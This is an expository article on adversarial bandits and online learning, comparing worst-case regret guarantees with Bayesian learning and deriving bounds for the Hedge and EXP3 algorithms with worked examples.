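# Adversarial bandits and online convex optimization as worst-case counterparts to Bayesian learning

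## What does it mean to learn without assuming how rewards arise?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and finds out how good an option was only after taking it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," American slang for a slot machine, and theorists call the options arms. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. Websites now face it when they choose which advertisement to show the next visitor.

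Proving anything about how well a learner will do normally requires an assumption about where the rewards come from. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways rewards might arise, and updates it as observations come in. Adversarial bandit theory makes no such assumption, so its guarantees must hold for every sequence of rewards, including one chosen to hurt the learner by an adversary with a copy of its code. Online convex optimization extends this worst-case view to learners that choose points in a convex set (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points) and incur convex losses. It also supplies much of the mathematics for bandits.

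The worst-case tradition began in the 1950s with David Blackwell's and James Hannan's work on repeated games. Hannan compared a player with an oracle who could see the entire sequence of play, as *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) recounts. Around 1990, computer scientists developed a version called prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster combines the advice of several experts without assuming that any of them is reliable. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) extended the approach to bandits with "no statistical assumptions whatsoever". The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), gave the model its usual technical name.

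### The repeated game

A learner and an opponent play T rounds with K arms. Before the first round, the opponent chooses a loss ℓₜ(i) between 0 and 1 for every round t and every arm i. In round t, the learner picks a probability distribution pₜ over the arms, draws an arm Aₜ from it and incurs the loss ℓₜ(Aₜ). The opponent may know the learner's full algorithm, but not the outcomes of its random draws. A learner is deterministic if pₜ always puts probability one on a single arm.

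Losses and rewards are interchangeable here, since an arm with loss ℓ has reward 1 − ℓ. The bounds on the losses matter because without them one unlucky round could outweigh all the others.

What the learner sees after each choice makes a large difference. With full information, it sees the losses of all K arms, including those it did not choose. With bandit feedback, it sees only ℓₜ(Aₜ). Cesa-Bianchi's 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a program that assigns one of ten labels to each item, then learns either the correct label or only whether its own label was right. In the second case, a wrong answer leaves nine possible labels. Prediction with expert advice is the full-information game with experts in place of arms.

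An oblivious opponent fills in the whole reward table before play starts. An adaptive opponent fills it in row by row and can base each row on the arms the learner has already drawn. The distinction matters only if the learner randomizes, because an oblivious opponent can simulate a deterministic learner in advance and write down the same table an adaptive opponent would have produced.

### From total loss to regret

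When the table can be arbitrary, worst-case total loss is useless as a goal because it is the same for every learner. The opponent can fill every cell with a 1, and then every learner loses exactly T, including one that always picks arm 1.

So the learner's loss needs a benchmark that rises when the losses in the table are high. The best arm in each separate round is too strict a benchmark, as Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) have readers show in an exercise in *Bandit Algorithms*. Suppose that in every round the opponent picks one arm uniformly at random, gives it loss 0 and gives all the others loss 1. Past rounds then contain no information about the next one, so any learner picks the good arm with probability 1/K and has an expected total loss of T(1 − 1/K), while the benchmark's loss is 0. Because this expectation averages over tables, every learner has an expected loss at least this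 large on at least one table.

The standard benchmark is the single arm that did best over the whole sequence. The learner's hindsight regret is

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(Aₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i),

and for a randomized learner one takes the expectation over its draws. On the table full of ones the regret is zero, as it should be, since no arm would have done better. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T on every table, so that its average loss per round comes to match or beat that of the best arm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the term vanishing regret for this.

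Orabona arrives at the same quantity in a way that makes it look less arbitrary. In each round, an opponent chooses a number in [0,1] and the learner guesses it, incurring a loss equal to the squared difference. If the opponent draws the numbers independently from one distribution, the best strategy is to guess the mean every time, which gives an expected total loss of T times the variance over T rounds. A learner that does not know the distribution should be judged by its excess over that loss. Since the mean is the single guess with the lowest expected total loss, the same comparison can be made without assuming a distribution, by subtracting the total loss of the best single guess in hindsight from the learner's total loss. This difference is the hindsight regret.

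Regret still compares the learner with the best fixed arm, a benchmark that suits a stationary world. Suppose there are two arms, where arm 1 has a loss of 1 in odd rounds, arm 2 has a loss of 1 in even rounds, and all other losses are 0. Always playing the same arm loses about T/2 over T rounds. A learner that spots the pattern can lose almost nothing, for a regret of about −T/2, but a learner that loses T/2 also has essentially no regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore warn against the common belief that adversarial algorithms are a good fit for changing environments. Such algorithms tolerate change, but they are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best fixed arm.

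Against an adaptive opponent, the formula is harder to interpret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that the opponent might have set different losses if the learner had played arm i throughout, so the second sum may not be the loss the learner would have incurred. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example, restated here in losses. An opponent sets every loss after the first round to 0 if the learner began with arm 1, and to 1 otherwise. A learner that began with arm 2 loses 1 in every later round, but its hindsight regret is at most 1, because all arms have the same loss from the second round on. One can instead compare the learner with what would have happened under another choice. By that measure, no learner can do well against both this opponent and its mirror image, which rewards beginning with arm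 2, because the learner's first choice determines all later losses and it must make that choice before observing anything.

Another drawback is that proofs often bound only the pseudo-regret, a weaker quantity that compares the learner with the arm whose expected total loss is lowest. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, note that a pseudo-regret bound that holds against every oblivious opponent also bounds expected regret, but that this may not be true for adaptive opponents.

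### Why the learner has to randomize

No deterministic learner can keep its regret small on every table of losses, even with only two arms. The learner's next choice depends only on what it has seen so far, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict it. In every round, the opponent gives loss 1 to the arm the learner is about to choose and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds, the learner's total loss is T. Exactly one arm has loss 1 in each round, so the two arms' total losses add up to T, and one of them is at most T/2. The regret is therefore at least T/2.

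With K arms, the same construction leaves some arm with a total loss of at most T/K, which raises the lower bound on regret to T(1 − 1/K). The bound holds even if the learner sees every arm's loss after each round, because the argument doesn't rely on hiding any losses. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits the result to Thomas Cover.

Randomizing helps even in a single round with two arms. A learner that is certain to pick arm 1 can suffer a regret of 1. If it tosses a fair coin instead, the opponent's best option is to put the loss on one arm, and the expected regret falls to 1/2. Over many rounds, though, tossing a fair coin is not enough. If arm 1 always has a loss of 0 and arm 2 always has a loss of 1, the learner's expected regret after T rounds is T/2, no better than the deterministic bound. The learner has to shift its probabilities towards the arms that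 have done well without becoming predictable enough to exploit.

A deterministic strategy nevertheless wins Orabona's guessing game. The learner guesses the average of all past numbers, and its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T on any sequence, even if the opponent sees each guess before choosing. The proof uses the fact that the average of t numbers moves by at most about 1/t when one more arrives. The benchmark therefore changes slowly, the learner stays close behind it, and round t adds at most 4/t to the regret bound. A learner choosing among arms can't move gradually from one to another, since there is nothing halfway between arm 1 and arm 2, but it can gradually change the probability of choosing each arm. Its expected loss in round t is Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i), which is linear in pₜ, and the distributions over K arms form a convex set. Randomizing thus turns a choice among separate arms into a problem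 of online convex optimization.

### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the environment and a prior over them. In the simplest case, each hypothesis assigns every arm a fixed probability distribution over losses. After each round, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If every loss is 0 or 1 and the learner initially considers all values of an arm's loss probability equally likely, then after n pulls of the arm, s of them with loss 1, it puts the probability of loss 1 on the next pull at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This formula is called Laplace's rule of succession.

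In a given environment of this kind, the learner's regret is its expected total loss minus T times the lowest mean loss of any arm. Bayesian regret is the average of this regret over the prior, and a Bayes-optimal learner minimizes it. For environments whose responses may depend on all the learner's past actions, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the best arm with the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from the history so far.

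A Bayesian learner does not need to randomize. Randomizing is equivalent to choosing a deterministic learner at random, so the resulting Bayesian regret is the average over those deterministic learners, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. This argument works because the prior is the same whatever algorithm the learner uses, whereas an opponent could choose rewards in response to the algorithm.

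A good prior can greatly reduce regret. Suppose the learner knows that one of two arms always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1, and considers each arm equally likely to be the better one. Its first pull reveals which arm is better, so its Bayesian regret is 1/2 however many rounds the game lasts.

All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. If an opponent swaps the two arms in that example after the first round, a learner that began with the good arm is left certain of a false hypothesis. The next loss it observes has probability zero under its posterior, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. If the learner keeps playing the same arm, its total loss is T − 1, while the other arm's is 1.

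Broader priors fail less severely, though sometimes in unexpected cases. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that predicts coin flips with Laplace's rule, assuming that the flips are independent and the coin has an unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, the learner's estimate of the probability of heads settles at 1/2, the best approximation its hypotheses allow. If they come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads and so on), the estimate swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

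Suppose the learner now bets on the likelier side in each round and incurs a loss of 1 when it is wrong. On the doubling runs, it is wrong in about a third of the rounds, as is the better of the two constant bets at the end of each run. It therefore has almost no regret, although its model is badly wrong. On the alternating sequence, it can lose every round. When the counts are level, it follows a fixed rule for ties. If the next flip goes the other way, the learner bets on that side, which now has the majority, and the following flip goes against it again. Each constant bet loses only half the time. The deterministic learner in the two-arm proof is defeated in the same way, but here the sequence was not designed to defeat it.

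Assuming realizability may not matter much for a coin or a drug trial. For a learner at large in the world, however, the assumption is extremely unrealistic, according to the essay on Bayesianism, because the world contains the learner and is far more complex than any hypothesis the learner can compute. The worst-case approach avoids this difficulty by admitting every table of bounded losses, so there is no true environment to leave out. In exchange, it compares the learner with only a modest benchmark, a single arm.

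### Minimax regret

Each learner has a worst table, the one on which its expected regret is largest. Minimax regret is the smallest such worst case that any learner can achieve:

Minimax regret = min over learners of max over tables of E[Regret].

In *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) review earlier results showing that the smallest regret a learner can guarantee with bandit feedback is of order √(KT), for K arms and T rounds. With full information, a learner can achieve a regret of √(T ln K / 2), which Lattimore and Szepesvári describe as asymptotically optimal. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, these expressions come to about 316 (up to a constant factor) and 107. A deterministic learner cannot guarantee regret below 9,000 in the same setting.

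| | Worst-case learning | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Losses lie in [0,1] | A prior over environments, with the true one among them |
| Minimizes | The largest expected hindsight regret on any table | Regret averaged over the prior |
| Guarantees | A bound on every table, relative to the best single arm | The lowest possible average regret if the prior is right |

The Bayesian guarantee is an average over the prior, so it can hide high regret in an environment that the prior makes unlikely. Regret against the best mean is never negative, so an environment's regret multiplied by its prior probability q cannot exceed the Bayesian regret. The regret in that environment is therefore at most 1/q times the Bayesian regret. This bound is weak when q is small, and there is no bound for an environment outside the prior. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's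 research on AI alignment, is a later attempt to combine the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. The learner keeps a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis may leave part of the environment's behaviour open, and the learner assumes the worst about that part.

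## How does exponential weighting relate to Bayes' rule?

With full information, a learner can guarantee a regret of √(T ln K / 2) by using a formula that looks much like Bayes' rule. Each arm i starts with a prior weight π(i), and these weights sum to one. If Lₜ₋₁(i) is the arm's total loss before round t, the learner plays arm i in that round with probability

pₜ(i) = π(i) exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Σⱼ π(j) exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(j)).

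The learning rate η > 0 determines how strongly past losses count. The learner can also update the weights round by round, multiplying each arm's weight by exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) and rescaling the weights to sum to one, just as a Bayesian multiplies by the likelihood and rescales.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits the exponential weights algorithm, also called weighted majority or Hedge, to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that the algorithm's probabilities minimize the expected past loss plus a penalty based on negative entropy. With bandit feedback, the learner must first estimate the losses it did not see.

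If η is close to 0, the learner barely moves from its prior. If η is very large, it almost always plays the arm with the smallest total loss so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. Like other deterministic strategies, follow-the-leader can incur regret of about T/2 with only two arms, as de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) illustrate in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*.

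As an example, suppose Hedge has three arms with equal priors and η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so that a loss of 1 halves an arm's weight. The weights start at 1 instead of 1/3 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 |

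The learner's expected total loss is about 1.82. The best arm, arm 1, has a total loss of 1, so the expected regret is about 0.82.

### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks the logarithm of the total weight, a quantity that theorists call a potential. Let Wₜ = Σᵢ π(i) exp(−ηLₜ(i)), which starts at W₀ = 1. The total weight is at least as large as the weight of any single arm, so for every arm i,

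ln W_T ≥ −ηL_T(i) − ln(1/π(i)).

A good arm therefore keeps the total weight from falling too far. The learner's own losses, on the other hand, push it down. In round t, the total weight changes by the factor

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)),

which is the average of exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) under the learner's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma states that ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −ηE[X] + η²/8 for any random variable X between 0 and 1. If hₜ is the learner's expected loss in round t, the logarithm of the total weight therefore changes by at most −ηhₜ + η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

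ln W_T ≤ −η Σₜ hₜ + η²T/8.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η yields

Σₜ hₜ − L_T(i) ≤ ln(1/π(i))/η + ηT/8.

With equal priors, the right-hand side is (ln K)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large when the learner reacts too slowly to find the best arm, and the second is large when it reacts too strongly to each loss. The terms are equal when η = √(8 ln K / T), and their sum is then √(T ln K / 2). For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this learning rate is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an arm's weight by about 4%.

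The proof does not require the opponent to fill in the table in advance. The opponent may even see pₜ before choosing the losses for round t, as long as it does not see which arm the learner draws in that round. The bound therefore covers expected hindsight regret against adaptive opponents, not only pseudo-regret.

A learner that does not know T can lower its learning rate each round. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), setting η to 2√(ln K / t) in round t guarantees regret of at most √(T ln K) for every T. This bound is about 41% larger than the one for a known T.

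### Logarithmic loss

Now suppose that each arm is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to outcomes. In round t, hypothesis i assigns probability fᵢ(y) to each possible outcome y, and this probability may depend on earlier outcomes. When the outcome yₜ occurs, the hypothesis incurs the logarithmic loss −ln fᵢ(yₜ). For example, a hypothesis that assigns rain a probability of 30% incurs a loss of −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, if it rains.

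The total loss of a hypothesis is then the negative log of the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. With η = 1, exp(−Lₜ₋₁(i)) is the likelihood of the past outcomes under hypothesis i, so Hedge multiplies the prior by the likelihood and normalizes, which is Bayes' rule. The total weight W_T is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole sequence under the learner's prior.

A forecaster also has an option that a learner choosing among arms lacks. It can announce the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, Σᵢ pₜ(i)fᵢ(y), which is the usual Bayesian prediction. The average probability of the observed outcome is exactly Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁, so the forecaster's loss in round t is −ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) and its total loss is −ln W_T. Since W_T is at least π(i) exp(−L_T(i)),

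total loss of the mixture − L_T(i) ≤ ln(1/π(i)).

This bound doesn't grow with T, because the proof no longer needs Hoeffding's lemma, only the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the bound for equal priors and calls it "arguably the simplest result one can imagine in online learning". The bound holds on every sequence, even if no hypothesis is true, so Bayes' rule has a worst-case guarantee.

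If every hypothesis gives probability zero to something that happens, all the losses are infinite and the guarantee is empty, as in the earlier example of the learner left certain of a false hypothesis.

### What the prior weights do

In these bounds, a hypothesis's prior weight limits how much extra loss the learner can incur by not knowing in advance that this hypothesis would do best. With a prior weight of 1/2, the learner's total logarithmic loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most 0.69. With a weight of one in a million, it exceeds it by at most 13.8. The bound on a Bayesian bandit learner's regret in an environment of prior probability q grew in proportion to 1/q, whereas the extra loss here grows at most logarithmically in 1/q. A forecaster can therefore include very unlikely hypotheses and still keep the bound small.

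The learner's list of options can also include whole strategies. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses this idea to reduce complicated forecasting problems to exponential weights with a suitable prior. Including strategies partly remedies the weakness of comparing the learner only with fixed arms. In the earlier example of two arms that took turns having a loss of 1, suppose the learner adds two strategies, one for each way of alternating between the arms. One of them has no loss. If all four options start with equal weight, the learner's expected total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most 83, compared with 5,000 for a fixed arm.

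If several hypotheses do well, their weights add up. When 100 of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses have a total loss of at most L, the mixture's loss is at most L + ln 10, whereas a single good hypothesis would guarantee only L + ln 1,000. The method therefore also works with a continuum of hypotheses, each with prior probability zero. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) gives a standard example, a close relative of Laplace's rule. After n coin flips with s heads, the forecaster puts the probability of heads at (s + 1/2)/(n + 1). On any sequence of T flips, its logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability by at most ln(2√T), which is about 5.3 for 10,000 flips.

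For bounded losses, the prior is harder to exploit fully, because the best learning rate η for competing with arm i depends on π(i), and the learner does not know which arm will be best. Orabona points out that no single η gives regret of order √(T ln(1/π(i))) for all arms at once, although algorithms based on a different strategy achieve this.

### Where the identity stops

The logarithmic-loss guarantee for coin flips covers the announced probabilities but not decisions based on them. It is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which a learner predicted with Laplace's rule, bet on the likelier side and lost every round on an alternating sequence. The learner's forecasts were not bad, since a forecast close to 1/2 has a logarithmic loss of about ln 2 whichever side comes up. It lost because it turned a tiny difference in probability into an all-or-nothing bet.

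Hedge avoids this problem by drawing an arm at random, but the random draw can add to its loss. For any losses and any η, the quantity −(1/η) ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁), which De Rooij and colleagues call the mix loss, corresponds to the mixture's loss. Its total exceeds the total loss of arm i by at most ln(1/π(i))/η. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, the forecaster's actual loss equals the mix loss. When a learner draws an arm, its expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 per round. The difference between the two losses is called the mixability gap. In the three-round example, the total mix loss is about 1.58 and the expected loss is 1.82.

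With η fixed at 1, this gap can add up to a regret proportional to T. Suppose two arms take turns incurring a loss of 1, starting with arm 1. In odd rounds the arms have equal past losses, so the learner's expected loss is 1/2. In even rounds arm 1 has the larger past loss, so the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.73, but arm 2 incurs the next loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected regret is about 1,155. With η tuned to 0.024, the regret on the same sequence is about 29. The learning rate therefore has to shrink roughly as 1/√T.

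Some other losses behave like logarithmic loss. For squared loss with bounded outcomes and predictions, averaging the hypotheses' predictions also keeps regret within a constant multiple of ln K. Orabona uses absolute loss to show that convexity alone is not enough. In the example, two equally weighted experts predict −1 and 1, and the outcome is one of those numbers. One expert's loss is 0 and the other's is 2, so the mix loss is below 1 for every η > 0, whichever outcome occurs. But any single prediction is at least 1 away from one of the outcomes, so no way of combining the experts can guarantee a loss as low as the mix loss.

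The weights are hard to read as beliefs once η is tuned to the length of the game. Terenin and Negrea (2025) write in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* that the update "resembles, but does not correspond, to Bayesian learning", because the learning rate makes the learner trust the data less. Suppose one of ten arms has no losses in the first ten rounds and the others each have a loss of 1 in every round. The tuned learner then plays the good arm with probability 0.89 if the game lasts 100 rounds, but with probability 0.15 if it lasts 10,000. A posterior over hypotheses about how the losses arise would not depend on how many rounds remain.

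When all losses are 0 or 1, a Bayesian model can reproduce Hedge's weights. Each hypothesis is that one particular arm has a loss of 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^η), while every other arm has a loss of 1 with probability 1/2. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the first probability is 48.9%, an advantage that is barely detectable over the whole game. A Bayesian who believed this model would still not choose as Hedge does, because minimizing expected loss in each round means playing the arm with the highest posterior probability. With equal priors, this amounts to following the leader.

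Bayesian forecasts can also match the best hypothesis and still be poor if every hypothesis is poor. Suppose a forecaster gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses about a coin, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with 10%. If 100 flips alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, each hypothesis has a logarithmic loss of about 120, and so does the Bayesian mixture. Always forecasting 50% would have given a loss of only 69. The mixture does worse because after each head it gives another head an 82% chance, and the next flip is always tails.

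If one of the hypotheses is true, the same bound also limits the forecasts' total expected error relative to the truth. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* measures the error of each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is the expected extra logarithmic loss from using the forecast instead of the truth. With equal priors, the expected total of these errors is at most ln K. For 10 hypotheses that is about 2.3, however many rounds there are, so most forecasts in a long game must be very accurate.

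### Learning rates below 1 in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians also use a learning rate, but they do so because their models may be wrong. In a generalized posterior, they raise the likelihood to the power η before multiplying it by the prior. The result is Hedge's formula with logarithmic loss. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows how much a smaller learning rate η can help. In one experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around 0. On tails, they set both to exactly 0. They then fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The correct curve, y = 0, was among the hypotheses, and only the assumption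 about the noise was false. With 100 data points, standard Bayesian inference overfitted and predicted poorly, while an η of about 0.4 gave good predictions. Standard inference also did well when they removed the points at zero, although those points lay exactly on the correct curve.

This failure is compatible with the guarantee for logarithmic loss. Grünwald and van Ommen write, "If one is interested in log-loss, standard Bayes is just fine". In their experiments, the mixture could have a lower logarithmic loss than the best single hypothesis, because a mixture of many curves can describe the uneven noise, which no single curve can. The average of those curves still predicted y poorly, as measured by squared error.

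Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each of several learning rates. At each step, it computes the expected logarithmic loss of a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, then selects the rate with the lowest total. A drawn hypothesis has a higher expected loss than the mixture when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree, so the method penalizes a large mixability gap. Choosing η to minimize the mixture's loss, the more obviously Bayesian approach, tended to give a value near 1 and did not improve the predictions.

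Hedge needs a small η because an opponent may exploit a learner that reacts strongly to losses, and the right η falls as the game gets longer. In the regression experiment there was no opponent, and the best η depended on how the model was wrong. Statisticians have not settled on a way to find the best η. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin (2023) in which no method consistently handled severe misspecification.

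The choice of η may matter less for prediction when data are plentiful. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a result showing that, for any bounded η, the predictions of a generalized posterior approach those of the best-fitting hypothesis as the sample grows. But the sample may have to be very large. When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with a high but finite number of dimensions, standard Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

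## How does EXP3 learn from one reward at a time?

Hedge updates every arm's weight using that arm's loss. A learner with bandit feedback can't do this because it sees only the loss of the arm it drew. Counting the unseen losses as 0 would make the arms it played most often look worst, because it would have recorded more of their losses. Auer and colleagues solved this problem with the EXP3 algorithm, which they introduced in 1995 and analysed in full in 2002. One of their examples is a sender who repeatedly picks a route through a communication network and finds out only the chosen route's loss.

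### Importance weighting

After drawing arm Aₜ, the learner estimates the loss of each arm i as

ℓ̂ₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i)/pₜ(i) if i = Aₜ, and ℓ̂ₜ(i) = 0 otherwise.

This importance-weighted estimate is usually wrong in any single round but correct on average. If an arm has a loss of 0.5 and the learner draws it with probability 1/4, the estimate is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. In general the mean is pₜ(i) × ℓₜ(i)/pₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i), so the estimate is unbiased for every arm that the learner might draw. Besides making the learner hard to predict, randomizing therefore lets it form these estimates, whereas a deterministic learner would have no way to estimate the losses of the arms it didn't choose.

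The estimate becomes less reliable as the arm's probability falls. Its mean square is ℓₜ(i)²/pₜ(i), so its variance is ℓₜ(i)²(1/pₜ(i) − 1). For a loss of 1, the variance is 1 if the learner draws the arm with probability 1/2, and 99 if the probability is 1/100.

### The algorithm

EXP3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It applies Hedge's formula to the estimated losses. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for losses, with a fixed learning rate η, the steps are:

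```
L̂(i) ← 0 for every arm i
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    p(i) ← exp(−η L̂(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−η L̂(j)) for every arm i
    draw an arm A from p
    observe its loss ℓ
    L̂(A) ← L̂(A) + ℓ / p(A)
```

The table below applies EXP3 to the three rounds of losses used earlier to illustrate Hedge, again with η = ln 2.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Arm drawn | Its estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
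| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 0.125, 1 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2.125 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.125, 1 | 0.17, 0.09, 0.74 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first round, Hedge would have halved the weights of arms 2 and 3. EXP3 leaves arm 3's weight unchanged and cuts arm 2's to an eighth, because a loss of 1 on an arm with probability 1/3 counts as 3. A loss of 0, as in round 3, changes no weights. An arm gains probability only when the learner observes nonzero losses on other arms.

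After three rounds, the learner strongly prefers arm 3, although arm 3 has a total loss of 2 and arm 1 has a total loss of only 1. This is because the learner happened to draw arm 3 in the one round when that arm had no loss. Over a long game with a smaller η, the effects of such chance draws tend to average out.

### Proof of the expected-regret bound

The proof follows Hedge's potential argument, with estimated losses in place of real ones. Let Wₜ be the average of exp(−ηL̂ₜ(i)) over the arms, where L̂ₜ(i) is arm i's estimated total loss after round t. As before, every arm i satisfies

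ln W_T ≥ −ηL̂_T(i) − ln K.

In round t the potential changes by the factor Σⱼ pₜ(j) exp(−ηℓ̂ₜ(j)), as before. Hoeffding's lemma is no help here because it needs losses in a fixed range, and an estimate can be arbitrarily large. But estimates are never negative, and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0. Together with the inequality ln(1 + z) ≤ z, this gives

ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −η Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̂ₜ(j) + (η²/2) Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̂ₜ(j)².

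Adding up the rounds, combining the result with the lower bound on ln W_T and dividing by η yields

Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̂ₜ(j) − L̂_T(i) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̂ₜ(j)².

This is called the second-order inequality for exponential weights because it contains the squared losses. It holds for any nonnegative numbers used as losses, whether or not they are estimates.

The next step is to replace the estimates with real losses. Only the drawn arm has a nonzero estimate, and its probability cancels, so Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̂ₜ(j) is exactly ℓₜ(Aₜ), the loss the learner incurred. The mean of L̂_T(i) is the arm's true total loss L_T(i), because each estimate is unbiased. For the squared term, the mean in round t is

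Σⱼ pₜ(j) × ℓₜ(j)²/pₜ(j) = Σⱼ ℓₜ(j)² ≤ K.

Taking expectations on both sides therefore gives

E[Σₜ ℓₜ(Aₜ)] − L_T(i) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηTK/2.

The algorithm works because of the cancellation in the squared term. If the learner draws an arm with probability 1/1,000, the variance of that arm's estimate can be near 1,000, but the inequality multiplies the squared estimate by 1/1,000. Each arm therefore contributes at most 1 per round in expectation, however rarely the learner plays it.

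Setting η = √(2 ln K / (TK)) makes the two terms on the right equal and gives a bound of √(2TK ln K). For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0068 and the bound is about 679. When T is unknown, the learner can use η = √(ln K / (tK)) in round t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of 2√(TK ln K) for this choice, or about 960 in the same example.

Because the proof fixes arm i before taking the expectation, it bounds only the pseudo-regret against an adaptive opponent.

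The original EXP3 used rewards and, with a small probability γ, drew an arm uniformly at random. Rewards make the exponents positive, and Auer and colleagues used a different inequality from the one above, which holds only for exponents up to 1. The uniform draws kept every arm's probability at or above γ/K, which kept the estimates small enough to meet that limit. Auer and colleagues proved a regret bound of 2.63√(TK ln K). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Stoltz (2005) with observing that the uniform draws are unnecessary.

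### The price of seeing one loss

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the full-information regret bound √(T ln K / 2) is about 107, compared with 679 for EXP3. EXP3's bound is larger by a factor of 2√K. The 2 comes from using a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma. The √K arises because a bandit learner sees one loss per round instead of K, so it needs about K times as many rounds to collect as much data. Since regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, having K times less data multiplies it by √K.

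When feedback falls between full information and ordinary bandit feedback, the smallest achievable regret does too. For example, drawing one arm may also reveal the losses of related arms, as a click on one advertisement suggests that the visitor would have clicked on similar ones. Suppose a graph links each arm to the arms it reveals, and let α be the size of the largest group of arms with no links between them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the smallest achievable pseudo-regret is then √(αT) up to logarithmic factors. The value of α ranges from 1 with full information to K with ordinary bandit feedback.

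No algorithm can avoid the factor of √K. Auer and colleagues proved that with K ≥ 2 arms and T ≥ K rounds, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some table of losses.

To see why, suppose that in each round every arm has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, except for one randomly chosen arm, whose probability of a loss of 1 is 1/2 − ε. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² draws of an arm, because the random error in an average of n draws shrinks only as 1/√n. In T rounds, the learner can draw each of the K arms only T/K times on average. If ε is about √(K/T), that is barely enough to tell the good arm from the others. The learner therefore spends a large fraction of the rounds on the other arms. Each of those rounds adds ε to its expected regret, so the total is of order εT = √(KT).

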